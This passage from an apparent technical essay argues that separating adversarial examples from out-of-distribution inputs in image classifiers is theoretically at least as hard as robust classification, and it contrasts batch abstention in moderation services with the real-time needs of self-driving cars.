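Assumptions about the training data help too. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for certain known training distributions, and most of its guarantees also hold against an attacker. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes such algorithms exponentially faster for several types of classifier. But the training distributions in both papers are mathematically simple, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bit strings. Photographs do not follow such distributions, so these guarantees do not yet apply to image classifiers.

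### What the results imply for separation

None of these papers deals with separation, and the argument below is the author's own inference from their results.

Suppose a three-way detector labels clean inputs correctly and, for every known input altered within a budget ε, either gives the correct label or reports "adversarial" or "OOD". If both reports count as rejections, Tramèr's theorem applies, and the detector can be converted into a classifier robust at ε/2. Ignoring computation time, separating adversarial from OOD inputs is therefore at least as hard as robust classification at half the budget. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data was about 79% accurate against attacks at 4/255, so a claim that a three-way detector was 95% accurate against every attack at 8/255 would have deserved a lot of suspicion.

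The detector would also have to recognise OOD inputs, which requires some restriction on what those inputs can be. Attacks make this restriction tighter because, as in robust OOD detection, OOD inputs must also be far enough from in-distribution ones.

Overlap is a smaller problem for telling successful attacks from ordinary inputs. The network gets every successful attack wrong, so attacks overlap only with the ordinary inputs it also gets wrong. If it is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, an ideal detector could separate equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs with an error rate of at most 0.5%. It could still confuse attacks with the network's ordinary mistakes, which may look exactly the same because "crafted" describes how an input was made. But a detector that could identify the network's mistakes would amount to a better classifier, and nobody has found an easy way to build one.

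Separating adversarial from OOD inputs would be fairly simple with a robust classifier that could also answer "none of these", because one could compare its answers with those of an ordinary network. "None of these" from the robust classifier would indicate an OOD input, and two different labels would indicate an attack or an ordinary mistake. But a car with such a classifier could already respond correctly to a road sign, and would need separation only to report the attack. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect separation to be easier than robust classification.

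A system may not need to tell adversarial examples apart from out-of-distribution inputs if abstaining on both is acceptable. A moderation service could collect a day's pictures, run an algorithm like Rejectron on them and send the rejected ones to a person. A self-driving car must respond to each road sign within seconds, so it cannot wait to collect a batch.
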